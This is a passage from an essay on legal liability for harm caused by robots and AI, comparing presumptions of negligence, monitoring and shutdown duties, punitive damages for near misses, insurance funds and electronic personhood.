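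A company could rebut the presumptions with evidence such as detailed published studies of how its system behaves and where it fails, and independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. The testers would have access to the data and code behind the company's own results. Any new use of the system would need a fresh review. The hybrid's maker would therefore have a reason to pay outsiders to test the car with ordinary households, including some that sometimes forget to plug it in.

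This would take time and money and might reveal trade secrets, though Rane would let companies share sensitive material only with trusted testers. The second presumption could also keep driverless cars off the road while their makers collected evidence, even if the cars were already safer than human drivers.

The best objection is that a company can disclose a danger without making its product safer. Rane expects companies to publish more about their products' dangers because doing so would make them less responsible for later accidents. Publishing helps a customer who reads the report and decides not to buy, but not a guest who has never heard of the car. A company could also hide the one important danger among hundreds of trivial ones. Courts would have to ask both whether the company published its findings and what it did about them.

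Rachum-Twaig proposes three more concrete duties. Designers and operators would have to monitor their robots for abnormal behaviour and warn people about it, include an emergency brake or another way to shut the robot down, and continue to support and repair the software. A company that failed to meet these duties would be presumed negligent. One that met them would be in a "safe harbour", where special doctrines such as product liability would no longer apply and victims would have to prove ordinary negligence.

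These duties don't require anybody to predict a particular danger. Banks and other companies already use such monitoring to detect new kinds of cyberattacks. A monitor might have detected that the hybrid had started its engine while parked, which is unusual even if the reason is harmless. The emergency brake would have been much less useful, because everyone who could have pressed it was asleep.

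Monitoring reduces privacy, since a robot's records also show what the people around it are doing. Rachum-Twaig therefore wants the records to leave out personal data. Shutting down a robot remotely can also be dangerous, for example if it is performing surgery or is on a motorway.

The safe harbour itself is harder to defend. Suppose the hybrid's maker had installed a shutdown button and monitoring that usually worked, and had issued regular updates. The relatives would then have to prove negligence, possibly against a company that had met every specific legal duty. They might be better off under existing product liability law, which does not always require proof of negligence. Rachum-Twaig answers that monitoring would produce evidence that could make negligence easier to prove. That may be true, but this evidence would help victims just as much if companies got no protection in return.

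### Disasters too large to pay for

A disaster that would bankrupt a robot's maker would raise the start-up's problem on a larger scale. Gabriel Weil, who also favours a broad view of foreseeability, proposes addressing this with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award them when a smaller accident was a near miss for a disaster too large for anybody to compensate.

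A developer worth $2 billion might have a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The developer could pay for only a tenth of that harm, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $18 billion, which amounts to an expected $1.8 million a year. If near misses happen in 1% of years, punitive damages of $180 million for each one would also amount to an expected $1.8 million a year. The developer would then have about the right incentive to prevent a disaster it couldn't fully pay for.

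The attack on Hugging Face shows why this might matter. The direct damage was limited, so ordinary compensation might be small compared with the danger that hundreds of uncontrolled agents could pose.

But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a small error would greatly change the award. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, the right figure would be $18 million instead of $180 million. American courts have also traditionally reserved punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards will be constitutional if they are much more than nine times the compensatory damages. Developers might also hide near misses or prevent only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. The proposal works best if the same precautions reduce both near misses and disasters.

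### Insurance, funds and robots as legal persons

Insurance can pay victims without anyone deciding who was at fault. In February 2017, the European Parliament recommended that the Commission consider compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robots. As Rachum-Twaig describes the scheme, producers would buy the insurance, and a fund would compensate victims. The scheme could limit the liability of producers that contributed to the fund and bought insurance. A public register would link each robot to its fund.

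New Zealand and Israel have no-fault schemes for injuries in car accidents. Such schemes can save legal costs and treat victims more equally, because payment does not depend on whether they can prove negligence. Under such a scheme, the hybrid's family would not have to show that the harm was foreseeable, so it would not matter how generally that harm was described.

Rachum-Twaig sees several difficulties with insurance. Insurers would have to set premiums for risks that nobody can estimate, and lawmakers would have to decide whether manufacturers, operators or users should pay the premiums. A robot could have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user, so a complete scheme would need many countries to agree. These problems are smaller for driverless cars, which stay mostly in one country and produce plenty of accident data.

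Insurance can also weaken the incentive to look for dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled people who dislike risk and do not know whether their activity is safe or dangerous. They can insure at an average price if they stay ignorant, but finding out could lower or raise their cost, so learning the truth is a gamble. They may therefore prefer not to have the information even when it is free, under strict liability as well as negligence. The result probably applies less to a very large manufacturer, which can absorb its own losses. Insurers can also strengthen the incentive to look for dangers by refusing to cover untested robots or by raising the premium after each accident.

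The Parliament's 2017 resolution also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Companies are legal persons, so the idea does not require robots to be conscious. A robot might own assets, perhaps from a bond paid by its manufacturer or a share of its earnings. Victims could then sue the robot without having to work out which of many people was responsible.

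In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law, ethics and other fields signed an open letter opposing the idea. They rejected the claim that liability would otherwise be impossible to prove, and argued that the proposal rested on an overestimate of what robots could do and a superficial understanding of their unpredictability. They also pointed out that a company has people who represent and direct it, and a robot would not. In 2020, the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

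Personhood also raises practical problems. Asaro asks whether each copy of a program would be a separate person, and how a court could punish one. Rane argues that personhood would create "AI strawmen" that are convenient to blame but impossible to punish, and would remove their creators' incentive to make them safe.

The size of the robot's assets matters most. If the robot in the testing example had a bond of $1 million and its maker owed nothing more, victims of a $10 million accident would go uncompensated for $9 million. The test would then reduce the maker's expected loss from $10,000 a year to $5,000, so the maker would not spend $30,000 on it. A larger bond would help, but compulsory insurance of the same size would also help and would not require making the robot a legal person.

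### Should some losses stay with the victim?

The table compares how the proposals would handle the seizure caused by flashing headlights, assuming that nobody was careless and that no reasonable car maker would have foreseen the danger.

| Rule | Who would pay for the seizure? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The neighbour |
| Strict liability for manufacturers | The manufacturer |
| Residual liability (Guerra and colleagues) | The manufacturer |
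| Rebuttable presumptions (Rane) | Probably the manufacturer, unless it had published thorough and independent tests |
| Duties and safe harbours (Rachum-Twaig) | The neighbour if the manufacturer had met its duties, otherwise the manufacturer |
| Punitive damages (Weil) | Nobody would pay extra, since this was not a near miss for a disaster |
| Compensation fund | The fund, and therefore everyone who pays into it |
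| Legal personhood | The car, up to the value of its assets |

There is a case for leaving the loss with the neighbour. If no affordable test would have revealed the danger, making the manufacturer pay would not have prevented the seizure, and using the courts to shift the loss costs money. The legal scholar David Vladeck argues that people should receive compensation for any harm AI causes. Rachum-Twaig disagrees, because some injuries go uncompensated under both main theories of tort law. Under one theory, liability depends on whether it would reduce the total cost of accidents, and under the other, on whether the defendant had a duty not to cause the injury.

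Liability can also keep useful products off the market, even when they are safer than what they replace. Suppose an ordinary car causes $500 of harm a year, but its driver pays for only $300 of it because the rest is nobody's fault. A driverless car causes $350 of harm a year, but its manufacturer is strictly liable for all of it and adds that to the price. Buyers would pay $50 a year more for a car that does $150 less harm, so some would keep driving themselves. Lawmakers could avoid this by making human drivers strictly liable too, or by subsidising the safer car.

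The case for leaving losses with the victim is weaker when the victim got nothing from the product. The neighbour did not buy the car or save any fuel. If the seizure led to losses of $2 million and the manufacturer had sold 100,000 cars, it could cover the losses by adding $20 to the price of each car. In a country with good public healthcare and disability benefits, taxpayers would already bear much of the loss, so leaving the rest with the victim would be less harsh. Asaro also warns that if people cannot get compensation for harm from AI, they may turn against even its useful forms.

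A compensation fund limited to injuries that nobody could reasonably have foreseen could cover cases like this without making manufacturers liable for everything. Such injuries should become rarer as experience accumulates. After the first well-publicised seizure, a car maker whose headlights caused another would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable, and the second victim could claim under ordinary negligence law.
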